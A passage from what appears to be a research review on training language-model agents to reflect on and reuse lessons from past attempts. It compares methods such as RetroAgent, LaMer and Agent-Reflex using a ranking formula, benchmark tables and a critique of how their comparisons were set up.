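A reflection can be useful without being correct. In a published MineSweeper example, the trained agent recommends a cell because it is not next to any revealed cell, then contradicts itself by reasoning from the revealed number beside it. The training reward depends on whether the next attempt succeeds, so it can reinforce a reflection that leads to better moves through faulty reasoning.

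### Choosing which lessons to show

LaMer's reflections help only with repeated attempts at one task. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to keep lessons for other tasks. After each training episode, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, judges whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. If the estimate exceeds the agent's best past success rate on that task, the agent receives the difference as an extra reward, so a failed attempt can still be rewarded for new progress.

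For a new task, the program discards lessons from tasks that are too dissimilar and ranks the rest by

α × similarity + (1 − α) × [utility + √(ln N ÷ n)]

A lesson's utility starts at 0.5 and moves towards the result of each episode that uses it. N is the total number of retrievals from memory, and n is the number of times this lesson has been retrieved. The square-root term raises the scores of lessons that have rarely been retrieved, like the bonus in the Anti-Persistence method. With α at 0.3 and N at 100, a lesson with a similarity of 0.9, a utility of 0.8 and 50 retrievals scores 1.04. A lesson with a similarity of 0.6, a utility of 0.5 and five retrievals scores 1.20, so it ranks higher.

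Utility is a rough measure of a lesson's value because it also depends on how easy the tasks were. RetroAgent makes half its training attempts without lessons, which would allow a direct comparison with the attempts that use them, but the ranking formula doesn't use that comparison.

The table shows success rates with Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning method on which RetroAgent builds.

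| Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | MineSweeper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ReAct | 31.2 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Untrained, Reflexion | 42.7 | 28.8 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LaMer | 82.3 | 61.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| RetroAgent, reflection not trained | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, reflection trained | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

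RetroAgent has the best result on every test. The WebShop scores, and possibly the others, are for a single attempt, which puts LaMer at a disadvantage because its training gives up some first-attempt success for later gains. Untrained Reflexion did better than ReAct here, so reflections can be useful even without training.

Much of RetroAgent's gain comes from changes to the training reward rather than from reading lessons. On WebShop, changing how GRPO adds up the rewards within an episode raised the success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of the full improvement. From there, adding lessons raised it to 78.6%, while adding the progress reward without lessons in the prompt raised it to 79.7%.

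The choice of lessons also mattered. Success fell from 74.7% to 70.1% when the program selected lessons by similarity alone, and to 69.5% when it used similarity and utility without the bonus. Each version had three runs, and results varied widely between runs, so either drop could be due to chance. But the full formula scored about nine points higher than both, which suggests that even an agent in training needs to be kept from repeatedly reading the same few lessons.

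Training the reflections rewards the agent for correctly judging its own success, not for writing lessons that later help. Without this training, the agent's judgments became less accurate as it got better at the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, the training raised WebShop success from 71.9% to 80.5% but lowered Sokoban success from 39.1% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two training goals interfered with each other.

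Removing the lessons at test time lowered the fully trained agent's first-attempt success on WebShop from 82.3% to 77.1%. After three attempts, the agent reached 99.0% with or without the lessons, while GRPO without memory reached 97.1%, about what three independent attempts would give. In Jiang and colleagues' WebShop test, which used a different model, GRPO's success barely rose across attempts, from 72.9% to 73.0%. Gains over an agent that retries therefore depend heavily on how much that agent's attempts vary.

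### Learning to recover without notes

Reflections can also help train an agent that no longer needs them once training ends. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model reflect after a poor attempt and try again. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt, and the model then learns to reproduce successful second attempts when given only the original task. In a version of Sokoban that withheld the rules, Qwen3-4B reached an average reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Olmo-3-7B gained less, reaching 0.20 compared with 0.04.

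In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a related approach for agents that use software tools. They built 557 simulated services, such as hotel booking, and made some tool calls fail with timeouts, missing records and other common errors. Nine models attempted the tasks. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also compared successful attempts with failed ones and wrote 1,170 rules for recovering from errors.

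Qwen3-8B then practised with these rules. In one kind of exercise, a program returned it to the point just before a mistake, showed it the relevant rule and kept the new attempt only if it succeeded. The program deleted the rule from the saved example, so the model learned to recover without being told how. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which a quarter of the attempts included faulty tools. The model also scored its own actions with and without the rule in its prompt, and training strengthened the actions that the rule made more likely.

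The trained agent acts without any rules or reflections in its prompt, so its success is evidence that training can teach recovery from errors, but not that training makes an agent better at using its own notes.

### Does the harm grow with task length?

Dong and colleagues also compared their agent with Reflexion and ExpeL, two methods that add feedback to the prompt of the untrained Qwen3-8B. They report that both scored below the plain model on VitaBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks, which cover deliveries, purchases in shops and travel bookings.

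| Benchmark | Plain Qwen3-8B | Reflexion | ExpeL | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 17.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 26.2 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 62.1 |
| BFCL V4 (tool calls) | 40.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 52.9 |
| ACEBench (tool use) | 54.0 | 64.0 | 44.0 | 78.0 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use in conversation) | 69.1 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 40.2 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 58.6 |

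Their explanation is that the model that failed also writes the critique. If a tool returns a believable but wrong answer, nothing in the prompt contradicts the failed plan, and the critique tends to repeat it. They did not examine the critiques to test this.

Task length alone doesn't explain the scores. τ²-Bench also has long interactions, yet both methods raised scores on it, and Reflexion gained 11.1 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL V4. ExpeL's largest loss was on ACEBench. Within VitaBench, at least three quarters of each method's loss came from in-store tasks, where the score fell from 24.8% to 11.0% for both. On tasks that combine several settings, the plain model scored 1.2%, so the score could fall by at most 1.2 points.

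The comparison may also mix different test procedures, because most of the baseline scores come from other papers. VitaBench's official score averages four runs. The plain model's fractional scores are consistent with that, but every Reflexion and ExpeL score for a VitaBench domain is a whole number, as expected from single runs of 100 tasks. If those scores do come from single runs, the in-store drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which makes it a plausible case of harm. A controlled test of task length, however, would have to vary the number of steps within one kind of task.

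Some of Agent-Reflex's 18.4-point average gain over the plain model comes from general practice with tools. Dong and colleagues reused the pool of reinforcement learning tasks from EnvScaler, which trains the same model without their recovery rules. EnvScaler averaged 50.9, more than halfway from the plain model's score to Agent-Reflex's.

### Better writers or better readers

Most of these methods train the writing and the use of feedback together. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* comes closest to separating them. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B acts with fixed weights. A second copy reads three or five of those episodes and rewrites the first copy's instructions. Training rewards the second copy for how well the first does when it replays the same tasks with the new instructions.

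On most task types held out from training, the trained writer's instructions worked better than an untrained writer's. A model with no training in using feedback can therefore benefit from better-written feedback, so poor writing accounts for part of the problem in these tasks. This is consistent with an example in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), in which a model's reflection was long and repetitive before training and concise afterwards.

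A fuller test, which none of these studies ran, would pair trained and untrained writers with trained and untrained readers on a task where feedback is known to hurt performance, such as the 5×5 MiniGrid room. If an untrained reader's performance recovered with a trained writer's notes, the problem would be the original notes. If performance recovered only with a trained reader, the problem would be how the untrained reader used the notes. Reinforcement learning could also help by weakening other habits, such as copying frequent actions, without improving how agents write or use notes.

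### Transfer to new tasks

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four of ALFWorld's six task types and tested them on the other two. On cooling an object and putting it away, LaMer scored 81.0%, ordinary reinforcement learning 58.1% and the untrained model 42.8%. On finding and placing two objects, the scores were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. The results don't include the number of attempts, so LaMer's lead may come partly from its advantage on retries.

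RetroAgent's transfer test in ALFWorld used the same types of task in new rooms. RetroAgent solved 92.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and all of them within three. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* used a harder test, training its writer on one benchmark and testing it on another. The writer's advantage carried over only in some cases between ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds.
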